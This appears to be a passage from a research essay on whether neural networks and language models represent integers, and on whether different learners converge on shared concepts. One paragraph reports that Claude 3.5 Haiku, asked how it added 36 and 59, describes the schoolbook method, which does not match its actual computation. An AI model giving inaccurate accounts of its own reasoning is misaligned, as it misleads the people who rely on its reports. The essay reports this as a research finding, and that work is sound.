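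A subspace can have perfect swap accuracy without representing the concept being tested. In another test, Geiger and colleagues had a language model judge whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, as "mammal" follows from "dog". They found a subspace with a swap accuracy of 100 per cent for the relation between the two words, but it held the words' identities, which are enough to work out the relation. Likewise, if swapping a subspace's contents turns 52 into 71, the subspace could hold only the digits 7 and 1, not a quantity.

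### Matching a quantity without number words

Researchers can also write a simple program that solves a task and look in the network for a separate subspace for each of the program's variables. They set aside one more subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with a version of the matching task that Gordon used with the Pirahã. A network received between 1 and 20 item tokens and then a signal, and had to produce one response token for each item and then stop. No token named a number. The researchers left examples with 4, 9, 14 or 17 items out of the training data, and trained each network to more than 99 per cent accuracy before they analysed it.

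They compared the networks with three programs. The table shows what each would store if there were three items.

| Program | After the three items | After one response | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count | 3 | 2 | The count is 0 |
| Two counts | 3 and 0 | 3 and 1 | The counts are equal |
| Fresh sum | No running count | No running count | Items (+1 each) and responses (−1 each) add up to 0 |

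Grant and colleagues first tested recurrent networks. When the responses used a different token from the items, these networks matched the one-count program best. If a swap changed the remaining count from 5 to 12, for example, the network would usually produce 12 more responses. Grant and colleagues call this count a symbol-like variable because it functions like a variable in a program but shows signs of being continuous.

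Two units in one network also rose and fell closely with the count. Swapping those two units alone produced the predicted behaviour only 40 per cent of the time, and the errors followed no clear pattern. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have been wrong about where the network represents the count.

The match was imperfect even in the best networks. Swaps worked less well when the counts were large or when the old and new counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues compare this with the size and distance effects in people. The resemblance is good for size but loose for distance, since people find numbers easier to compare when they are further apart. The networks also had more practice with small counts, because every count to 15 passes through the smaller numbers.

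The match failed when the task was changed slightly so that items and responses were the same token. The standard search then found no subspace that behaved like a count. A looser search, in which the directions for different variables need not be at right angles, brought swap accuracy above 95 per cent for both the one-count and the two-count program. The looser search therefore lets researchers control the network's behaviour but does not show which program the network resembles. Both programs can fit because subtracting one of the two counts from the other gives the single count.

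Small transformers solved the same task without keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state after the first of two layers with one from a different sequence, and in 96 per cent of cases this did not affect the transformer's behaviour. It was recomputing the answer from all the tokens at every step, as in the fresh-sum program, with some help from the tokens' positions. The researchers prove that a transformer can pass a running state along by only one step per layer, so two layers can't carry a count up to 20. A model that writes out its steps can get round this limit by reading its own text.

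These networks all match sets one to one, as Hume's principle requires, but only some of them contain anything like a number. The recurrent networks show that a learner can develop an exact count without number words, which bears on the debate about the Pirahã. But their training program corrected every inexact match, and no human community offers anything like that. The researchers tested no more than 20 items, and the four numbers left out of training lay between numbers the networks had practised.

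### One pattern for text and images

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a much larger system, Gemma4-12B-it, an open model that accepts text and images. They gave it additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the same printed sum, and had it answer without writing any steps. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they searched for 22 directions in the hidden state just before the answer, at layer 43 of 48. Although 22 directions make up a tiny part of a hidden state with 3,840 values, swap accuracy ranged from 69 to 86 per cent.

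The model can reach 52 from 17 + 35 in text or from 91 − 39 in a picture. To find out whether it represents 52 in the same way in both cases, Juan and colleagues borrowed the directions from one condition and used them for swaps in another. They measured the result as

recovery = (borrowed − random) ÷ (own − random)

Each term is a swap accuracy, measured with borrowed, random or the condition's own directions. A recovery of 100 per cent means the borrowed directions work as well as the condition's own.

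Recovery averaged 77 per cent between addition and subtraction in the same format, but only 53.2 per cent between text and images with the same operation. The model therefore doesn't represent numbers from text and numbers from images along quite the same directions.

The patterns could still have the same shape but differ in orientation and size. To test this, the researchers took the change in the hidden state that turns one number into another in text, rotated and rescaled it, and applied the result to a picture problem. They fitted one rotation and one scale for each pair of conditions and tested them on sums not used in the fitting. Recovery rose to 91.4 per cent. Rotation alone gave 72 per cent, random rotations gave almost nothing, and a more flexible mapping that could also stretch and skew the pattern reached only 96 per cent. The steps between numbers were about a third smaller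 in images than in text.

The figures of 53.2 and 91.4 per cent come from slightly different tests. In the second, the edit uses the image condition's own directions, and only the pattern of change comes from text. The improvement therefore means that how numbers relate to one another in text almost completely predicts how they relate in images, not that rotation repaired the text directions.

The researchers also chained the maps, for example going from text addition to image subtraction through image addition. Recovery averaged 80 per cent with chained maps and 81 per cent with directly fitted maps across the four routes that change both format and operation. This is good evidence that a single pattern underlies all four conditions, and it is relevant to theories that different inputs lead to similar representations.

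This result is weaker evidence of a concept that covers both symbols and objects. The pictures showed printed digits, so the model was reading the same notation in two formats. Connecting the digit 7 with seven crackers, as a child does, is harder, and a picture of 52 crackers would have been a better test of whether the model can make that kind of connection.

### The number behind the digit

All four conditions end with the model writing a digit, so the shared pattern might represent only the digit it is about to write. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and its output layer chooses among the ten digits using differences along nine directions. Juan and colleagues rotated their 22 directions so that nine contained everything the output layer could use for this choice, leaving thirteen that it couldn't use.

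Removing the digit directions reduced swap accuracy for text addition from 83 per cent to under 1 per cent, while removing nine random directions left it at 63 per cent. The thirteen hidden directions alone seldom changed the answer.

Those thirteen directions still encoded the number, even though the output layer couldn't read them. The researchers fitted maps between conditions using 80 of the 100 possible answers, then checked which of the other 20 each translated state was closest to. The closest answer was correct 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Thirteen random directions that the output layer also couldn't read gave 38 per cent, so information about the number is spread widely, but the chosen directions hold more of it.

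In the next experiment, the model was given 17 + 14, which makes 31. The researchers replaced the nine digit directions with those from a sum that makes 52, and the thirteen hidden directions with those from a sum that makes 57. Both numbers begin with 5, and the model gave this shared first digit a probability of 96.5 per cent, the same as when both sets of directions came from one sum. When the researchers then supplied that digit, the model ranked the second digit of the number in the hidden directions, in this example the 7, as the most likely to come next in 77.6 per cent of cases. So by the time the model writes the 5, it has already computed the 7 and holds it in a form that doesn't affect the current digit.

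Juan and colleagues conclude that the model first forms an abstract number and then writes it out. Their results support the second part of this claim better than the first. When the two numbers differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67, the most common result was a hybrid, 57. The hidden directions supplied the 7 but not the 6. Because no answer had more than two digits, only one digit was ever left to write, and the model might be storing just that digit. Sums with three-digit answers would help test this. If the hidden directions hold a whole number, swapping in 571 for 524 should change both later digits.

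The hidden pattern also appears outside arithmetic. When the researchers asked the model to repeat the number 43, its hidden state fitted the pattern from sums about as well as the sums fitted one another. This may mean that the pattern represents a number however the model arrived at it, or that it is specific to numbers the model is about to write. In six other open models, Dai and Fan found that the number appears in the part of the hidden state that delivers a count to the output at nearly the same depth whether the model counts or only copies a number. They describe this part as a general channel for numerical output.

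### A rotation that adds one

Representing the successor function takes more than a separate state for each number, because the step from 6 to 7 has to be the same as the step from 52 to 53. To look for such a step, Juan and colleagues lined up the four conditions and fitted a single rotation that moves the state for each number as close as possible to the state for the next. They used only text additions and left some numbers out.

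For numbers left out of the fitting, the rotated state was closest to the correct successor in 67 per cent of text addition cases. The same rotation, without refitting, achieved 65 per cent for image addition, 70 per cent for text subtraction and 68 per cent for image subtraction. With no rotation or a random one, the figure was close to zero. The model's arrangement of numbers therefore contains a rough "+1" that holds for numbers and conditions not used to find it.

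The model doesn't seem to use the rotation to add one. When Juan and colleagues applied the rotation inside the model, the complete answer went up by one in only 9.5 per cent of cases. Repeating the rotation to add two, three or more gave worse and worse results. They describe the rotation as a local regularity and don't claim that the model does arithmetic this way.

A rotation also can't be the whole successor function, because repeating any rotation enough times brings every point back arbitrarily close to where it started. Numbers far apart would then have almost the same state. This is the looping number system of Rips and colleagues again, although the loop could be very long.

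### The same tests on other models

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three earlier models, including Llama3.1-8B, add using periodic features, which repeat at fixed intervals such as every ten numbers. Gemma has these features too, and its hidden states form a clear circle of last digits from about layer 35. To test how much the features matter, Juan and colleagues ranked the directions in each model's subspace by how well they lined up with the periodic features, then swapped only the top eleven. This recovered 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama but only 23 per cent in Gemma. Gemma's other eleven directions recovered 7 per cent alone, and the full effect appeared only when the researchers swapped both groups together.

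One model may therefore rely mostly on the circle that researchers can see in its hidden states, while another uses its circle little. This is a good reason not to treat the periodic features in other models as evidence that they all add the same way. It may also explain why some interventions failed, since an edit limited to the visible circle would have missed most of what Gemma uses.

Juan and colleagues repeated their main tests on Ministral-3-14B, another model that accepts text and images. The hidden part of the subspace again identified left-out numbers, with 93 per cent accuracy, although random directions reached 72 per cent. As before, changing the hidden part had almost no effect on the first digit. It made the swapped-in second digit the model's top choice in 39 per cent of cases, up from 5 per cent.

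The effect in Ministral has the same direction as in Gemma, but the control is much weaker. Ministral's swap accuracy was only 30 to 40 per cent with 32 directions, so much of what determines its answers must lie outside the subspace. The replication didn't cover the "+1" rotation or the role of periodic features. All the main results concern addition and subtraction below 100. In Gemma, multiplication was more spread out and changed from layer to layer, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

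### Estimating the space left on a line

Models also use quantities that nobody has asked them about. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line has 42 after the words "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and its full stop, so the model predicts a line break. When the text describes tin instead, the word fits and the model writes it.

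People can see how much space is left on a line, but the model receives only tokens and has to work out how many characters each contains. Its first layers add up the characters so far on the current line and represent the total as a position along a curve. The model represents the width of earlier lines along a similar curve. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other positions, rotate one curve to line up with the other when the current count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output estimates how many characters remain. A later stage compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

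Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's representation of the count. They replaced the part of the hidden state that represented 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Changing six dimensions was enough to produce this effect. Removing those dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where a line break came next.

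The model's tracking of character count resembles the approximate number system more than counting. A probe of the early layers typically missed the true count by about five characters. The model's internal components for character count respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and these ranges widen as the count rises, just as people's sense of quantity gets coarser for larger amounts. The model also advances by whole tokens, so a six-letter token adds six to the count at once. The study shows that training on text alone can produce a working sense of amount. A network would need something like this to rule out a looping number system the way the theory says children do. It is unknown whether the model ever connects this sense with its number words.

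### Two routes to 95

Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. One route produces an estimate near 92. The other uses what amounts to a memorised table of single-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model also uses the table for sums written without a plus sign. Anthropic's researchers found that it used the entry for 6 and 9 when predicting the year of a journal volume, which required adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded, though nothing had instructed the model to add. When they replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. An integer concept should be general in this way, but the intervention changed only the last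 digit of the result.

When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method, which is a poor guide to how it calculated the sum. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method of calculating them.

Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be a product of the tools. Interventions on the two routes work, so both routes probably exist, but there may be others.

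### A count that keeps going

For numbers below 100, Gemma comes fairly close to having integer concepts. Its state for 52 is distinct from the digit the model is writing, has the same place in the pattern whether the model adds or subtracts, and affects the answer. Nobody has found a component in Gemma or any other language model that maps any number to the next one.

Counting is an obvious way to study how models use number, because a model that counts a row of items has to add one for each. Dai and Fan eventually changed the count in their six open models. Shifting the hidden states at all the item positions, halfway through the network, changed the answer in three of them. They also replaced the hidden states of the last few items with those from another row, and the models continued counting from that row's count. The same kind of edit worked when the models were tracking objects, so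 it may transfer whatever information the model is tracking at the time.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for models that count relevant records in a long text while writing out their reasoning. Internal states copied from one run steered the count in another, but they also carried the content of the current record. The study does not identify which part of the network increases the count when the model finds another record.

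Other interventions change the count a model gives, but they concern how the count reaches the output and don't explain how the model produced it. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, pushing a small vision model's hidden state along the direction that a probe associated with count improved the model's counting by about 6 to 8 percentage points on two sets of pictures. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 when a list contained "apple" ten times. The 8 came from a single late component, and disabling that component changed the answer.

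Some mistakes suggest that models don't count by repeating a single step. Past the point where Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped counting reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was always correct. Skipping items would rarely produce an error of exactly 100. The model seems to keep the hundreds separately from the rest of the count, but it reasons in writing before it answers, so the error may have occurred in that written reasoning.

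The experiments also cover small ranges, with up to 20 items, answers up to 99, and lines of up to 150 characters. Wider ranges alone wouldn't settle the matter, because no hidden state or brain can hold a distinct value for every whole number. An unending series of numbers has to come from a rule that works on numerals of any length. For written numbers, the rule is to raise the last digit by one and carry if it was a 9. A good experiment would find the component that turns 6 into 7, disable it, and ask the model both what comes after 4,999 and how many apples there are when one is added to six. If the model failed at both, that would be good evidence that it uses a single successor rule. If it failed at only one, it would have separate routines, as a child seems to when she can count out six fish but can't say how many apples there are after someone adds one to five.

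There is even less evidence about how this structure arises. Grant and colleagues tested their recurrent networks throughout training and found that swap accuracy began to rise and levelled off at about the same times as task performance. The networks apparently didn't learn separate responses for separate numbers and unify them later. Children, by contrast, learn "one", "two" and "three" one at a time before they understand counting. But the networks were small and had a single task, and the researchers studying Gemma, Ministral and Claude examined finished models. Researchers could run the same swaps on successive versions of Olmo to see whether a shared pattern for number appears before, while or after the model learns to do sums correctly.

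## Whether different learners converge on the same concepts

Gemma represents 52 in almost the same pattern whether the sum appears as text or as a picture. Learners with less in common, such as a child and a language model, may also arrive at similar concepts of number. If they do, it may be because any good learner would discover numbers in the world, or because both learned them from people. The same uncertainty about the explanation applies to other concepts, including moral ones.

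### Three hypotheses

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes mainly from John Wentworth, is that any capable learner, including an AI system or an alien, will find the same short summaries of the things it deals with, and that most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. An exact description of its atoms would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but someone building a cart needs only a few, such as the wheel's size and how fast it turns. The other details make almost no difference to anything far from the wheel.

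One objection to convergence is that people's own concepts differ. *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about whether a colour is blue or green, or how "freedom" applies to a case. A defender can reply that there is a limited set of useful ways to summarise the world, and that a learner's surroundings determine which of them it acquires. People who have never met snow have no concept of it, but they would soon form one in a blizzard. This weaker version of the hypothesis is more plausible but predicts less. AISafety.info acknowledges that the hypothesis still lacks a good technical definition, so it is hard to say what would refute it.

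Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene. The hypothesis predicts that networks will become more alike as they get larger and more capable, even if one is trained only on pictures and the other only on text.

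According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which dates from May 2026, learners with similar data, tasks and designs should form similar concepts, but the similarity may disappear when one of these changes. The hypothesis draws on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast, although their ancestors looked nothing alike. Squid swim in the same water, but they have no backbone and look quite different. The hypothesis also predicts that concepts that agree in ordinary cases may differ in cases that are found only by searching hard for a disagreement.

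This last hypothesis is the weakest of the three, so almost any evidence of agreement between learners fits it. Agreement supports the other two only if it persists when the learners and their data change.

### Why pictures and text might lead to the same place

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect networks to converge. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways there are to do them all. If there is a best solution, a larger network is more likely to find it. Training also favours simple solutions, which should stop large networks from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

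They also describe an idealised world in which agreement is certain. Each learner there has to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. The best embeddings for this task make the similarity between a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose cups and saucers each appear in one scene out of ten. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in one scene out of a hundred. If they actually do so in one out of twenty, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.6. A learner that sees photographs of the scenes and a learner that reads descriptions of them will both arrive at 1.6, as long as each scene has exactly one photograph and one description.

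Different learners arrive at fairly similar representations of colour. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the result with colour representations in language models. In both, the similarities between colours resembled those that people perceive.

Pictures and sentences usually don't match one to one, because many captions can suit one picture and some sentences suit no picture. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect two networks to agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

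To measure agreement, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image network represents most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. If three of those captions belong to three of the ten pictures, the score for that picture is 0.3. In general,

score = neighbours in common ÷ k

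where k is the number of neighbours, and the final score is the average over all the pictures. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

Among 78 image networks, those that did best on a range of visual tasks also agreed most with one another. Better language models agreed more with image networks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score between text and images was only 0.16, meaning the networks shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is poor agreement or good agreement obscured by noise.

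### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis in 2026

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on widely used measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common. When hidden states are long and samples are few, similarities can arise by chance on some measures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances of a lucky match.

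Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a caption about a dog, and computing the whole score again many times. They took the level τ that shuffled data rarely exceeds as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

Any score below τ counts as zero. The researchers applied this rule to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a widely used measure that compares the whole arrangement of the samples, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that networks become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

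Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that networks agree in detail even on which pictures are neighbours. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a handful of cars, so two networks can pick the same ones because they have few others to choose from. Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the set from which the networks choose neighbours.

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 pairs | Score with 15 million pairs |
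|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| One nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

When a dataset contains more cars, an image network's nearest neighbour for a given car may be one photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make. Scores stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared was kept at one per cent of the dataset's size. Both kinds of network therefore group cars together but differ in which cars they represent as most alike.

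*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of millions lie much closer to the original picture than ten out of a thousand, which makes the larger test stricter. That is correct, but it can't explain the whole result, because pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test. The reply is stronger on the overall arrangement of the samples. Its corrected scores still rose with language model size when they came from the middle or last layers instead of the best match. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

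Short captions might also hide agreement between text and image networks, since they leave out most of what is in a picture. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words, when text and image networks still agreed much less than two image networks do. Missing information can't be the only obstacle, unless even the long captions left out what matters.

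Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with image networks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to the noisy Wikipedia captions. They tested 21 language models with detailed captions that people had carefully written for pictures. With these captions, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with an image network was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when they cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length.

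With good captions, text and image models scored above 0.3, higher than some systems trained to match pictures with text. Models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their results show that better models agree more about broad categories, not that the finer disagreements are going away.

### A shared concept or a shared source

Even a perfect score would not show why two networks agree. On the web, unicorns appear with horses and rainbows in both pictures and stories. An image network and a language model would therefore probably represent unicorns similarly, which would raise their score even though neither has learned anything about a real animal.

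The formula for the idealised world has the same weakness. It contains only probabilities of things occurring together, which a learner has to estimate from its data. If both learners' data come from the same people, both estimates will reflect what those people chose to photograph and write about. People usually write a caption while looking at the picture, so the agreement between a picture and its caption partly measures how well the writer described it. Koepke and colleagues point out that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce the broad agreement they found.

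Shuffling the captions doesn't solve this problem, because it only tests whether a match is better than chance, and matches due to a common source would pass that test. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that networks converge, but notes that researchers don't agree on what they converge to, and that the networks alone are unlikely to explain it because representations also depend on the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further and argues that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, and that researchers need a way to establish what a representation is about before treating similarity as evidence of a shared reality.

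Two networks may agree because they learn about the same world or because the people who produced their training material describe it in the same way. To test this, researchers could train the networks on material from groups of people who describe the same things differently, or train one on measurements that no person selected. If the networks still agreed, the world would be a better explanation than the people's descriptions.

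### Choosing the odd one out

Comparisons with people have the same problem, but they show where networks agree well with people and where they agree poorly. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a tiger, a leopard and a teapot, and chooses the one least like the other two. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a public collection of 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects. These objects can form more than a billion sets of three, so researchers have to infer most similarities from a small sample.

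Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the task to two models that are now old. ChatGPT-3.5 judged written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 judged pictures. They then gave each object a position along 66 dimensions, choosing the positions that best predicted the models' 4.7 million answers.

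Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives the examples of being related to animals and having a fine-grained pattern. The models' dimensions closely matched those from human choices, and also matched activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Nobody had told the models which dimensions to use, but they had learned from enormous amounts of human writing about animals, tools and food. The study therefore shows that such data can produce human-like similarities, but not that other data would.

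The match is also incomplete. People agree with one another on only about 68 per cent of these choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, so no model could be expected to do much better. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from language models fell short of this limit and differed from people's on dimensions that depend on vision. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared about 4,442 word concepts in people and models. It similarly found that models trained only on text matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on features that depend on them. These gaps are evidence against the idea that learners can acquire every concept from any kind of data about the world.

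The training task also affects how closely a network's concepts resemble people's. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared two image networks with the same design, starting weights and training pictures. One learned to name categories, while the other learned to produce a language model's representation of each picture. The second network matched people's similarity judgements better. Training on category names rewards a network for separating a dog from a wolf but does little to reward it for representing them as similar. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis well, since changing only the task changed how closely the network matched people.

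### The same categories with different insides

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, grouped into 34 categories such as birds and furniture. People had rated how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

Shani and colleagues used a standard program to group the items by their representations in more than 40 language models. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. At their best layers, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. This is a problem for anyone who expects more capable models to have more human-like concepts, but it doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns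 agreement between networks.

The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representation of each item was to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. This is a narrow test, because a model might represent robins as typical birds in some way other than the distance between the two words. But the result shows that two learners can draw similar boundaries around a category and arrange its members differently.

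Shani and colleagues then compared how efficiently people and models group the items. They scored each set of groups by

L = complexity + β × spread

where lower is better. The spread is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their group, and β sets how much it counts. For N items, complexity is

log₂ N − (1 ÷ N) × Σ (group size × log₂ group size)

If eight items are split into two groups of four, for example, knowing an item's group gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information about which item it is. With four groups of two, it gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, because fewer items remain possible. Every set of groups from a model had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information aggressively, while people keep details that are useful for flexible reasoning.

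The comparison favours the models, however, because the spread depends on distances between their own representations, and the sorting program chose groups that make those distances small. Human categories would probably look inefficient on this measure even if people's minds compressed information just as much, because people didn't choose them to fit a language model's representations. The poor match on typicality is better evidence of a difference between people and models than the efficiency score.

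### Pictures that fool only the network

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's score for a wrong answer, such as "car" for a picture of a dog, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises that score. In a standard test, each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person still sees the dog, perhaps with faint noise, but the network classifies the picture as a car.

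Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, see adversarial attacks as a sign that people and networks have learned slightly different ways of classifying. Ordinary tests don't reveal the difference because the two agree on ordinary pictures, but an attacker finds it by searching for the pictures on which they disagree most. The odd-one-out and category studies test only whether people and networks agree on most cases, which is a much weaker condition than agreeing on all of them.

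Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that attacks can fool networks partly because a network usually gets one sharp, still picture, while people see an object from many distances and with constantly moving eyes. So they gave their network four versions of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with some noise, small shifts and changes of colour. They also let several layers contribute to the answer, because an attack that makes the last layer respond to a picture of a dog as if it showed a car often leaves the earlier layers responding to a dog.

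Attacks on the new network tended to make changes that people could understand. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white parts as snow. This looks like good evidence for the convergent abstraction hypothesis. Training on ordinary pictures had been enough to produce a concept that matched people's on such pictures, but a closer match seemed to require a particular way of processing images.

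Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported that the network resisted attacks nearly as well as the best available methods, or better. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the released code, attacked it again, and found it less resistant than reported (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*). The table gives the percentage of pictures it still classified correctly under attack, for sets with ten and a hundred categories.

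| Attack | Ten categories | A hundred categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 64 |
| Standard attack | 62 | 48 |
| Stronger attack | 11 | 14 |

The standard attack failed because the noise and the way the network combined its layers hid the direction in which an attacker should change the pixels. The stronger attack found that direction by averaging over the noise and combining the layers in a simpler way.

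The first version of this stronger attack also had a mistake, which let it change some pictures by up to twenty times the permitted amount (Fort, 2025, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*). The figures in the table come from the corrected attack. Fort adds that attacks within the limit often produce changes that make sense to people. Zhang and colleagues agree that some do, but found others that don't.

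The multi-resolution training therefore made the network's concepts look more human, but they still didn't match people's when images were altered to mislead the network. This supports the warning that agreement can be fragile, but gives little support to the idea that training at several resolutions fixes this. The comparison with people is also uneven, because nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer. It is therefore unknown how well human concepts would hold up against an equally thorough search for misleading changes.

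### What this implies for number

Whole numbers look like an ideal natural abstraction. Three and two make five for sheep, coins or stars, so a learner that knows this doesn't need a separate fact for each kind of object. Any learner in a world of separate, lasting objects could use this knowledge.

Yet the sense of number that appears with little or no teaching is approximate. Children take years to master exact numbers above three or four, even with adults helping, though they learn what snow is far more easily. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that exact large numbers become useful only to people who trade or keep records. That is reasonable, but it makes the concept depend on the learner's needs, as it does under the convergent abstraction hypothesis.

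The nearest-neighbour score is a poor test of whether two learners share the integer concept. One learner might place the numbers at equal intervals along a line, and another might place them on a logarithmic scale. On both lines, the two nearest neighbours of 7 are 6 and 8, and those of 70 are 69 and 71. The score would be almost perfect, although only the first learner represents adding one as a step of the same size everywhere. Even that learner might have no rule for going beyond the last number on its line. Fu and colleagues found a related problem inside networks, where the same repeating waves appeared whether or not a probe could read the last digit.

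Herbst and colleagues also found no significant link between a language model's agreement with image networks and its score on mathematical word problems, although they did find a strong link for science questions. This is not surprising, since pictures and captions of everyday scenes contain much more about cats and kitchens than about arithmetic. The general evidence for the Platonic hypothesis therefore has little bearing on number.

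The experiments on number mostly favour the convergent abstraction hypothesis. Whether a network kept a running count depended on its design. The periods in networks trained on addition depended on the base of the numerals, and how far one leading model could count depended on the punctuation between the items.

The most serious obstacle to drawing wider conclusions is that language models learn from people who already have integers. Their training text contains count lists, sums, prices, recipes and explanations of arithmetic. Suppose we want to know whether any capable learner would discover integers, or only learners with access to human data. The strength of the evidence from a learner that does have integers is

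P(it has integers | any capable learner finds them) ÷ P(it has integers | only learners with human data find them)

A language model learns from human text, so it is likely to have a concept of integers whether or not experience of the world is enough to produce one without people. Suppose the probability is 0.95 if the world is enough and 0.9 if it isn't. The ratio is then 1.06, and finding integers in the model hardly favours either view. For a learner that had never had anything from people, the second probability might be 0.05. The ratio would then be 19, and finding integers in that learner would be strong evidence that the world is enough.

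No language model comes close to being such a learner. On a smaller scale, Zeng and colleagues' networks failed to work out zero without examples, which counts against the idea that learners readily fill in a missing number on their own.

Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks developed exact counts without number words, but their training required exact matching. A fairer test would put a learner in a simulated world with separate objects, give it goals such as gathering or sharing food, and never reward exact counting directly. If learners of several designs developed a rule that worked for sets larger than any they had encountered, that would be good reason to think the concept of integers doesn't have to come from people.

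Children don't provide this test either, because they learn the count list from adults. Human history may be more informative, since separate societies have developed number words from different starting points. Those in Hup, for example, seem to have come from tallies. But the people in all of those societies had the same kind of brain, and fingers to count on. Their agreement shows that people can reach exact numbers by more than one route, but not whether a very different learner would look for them.

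## What the number case implies for learning human values

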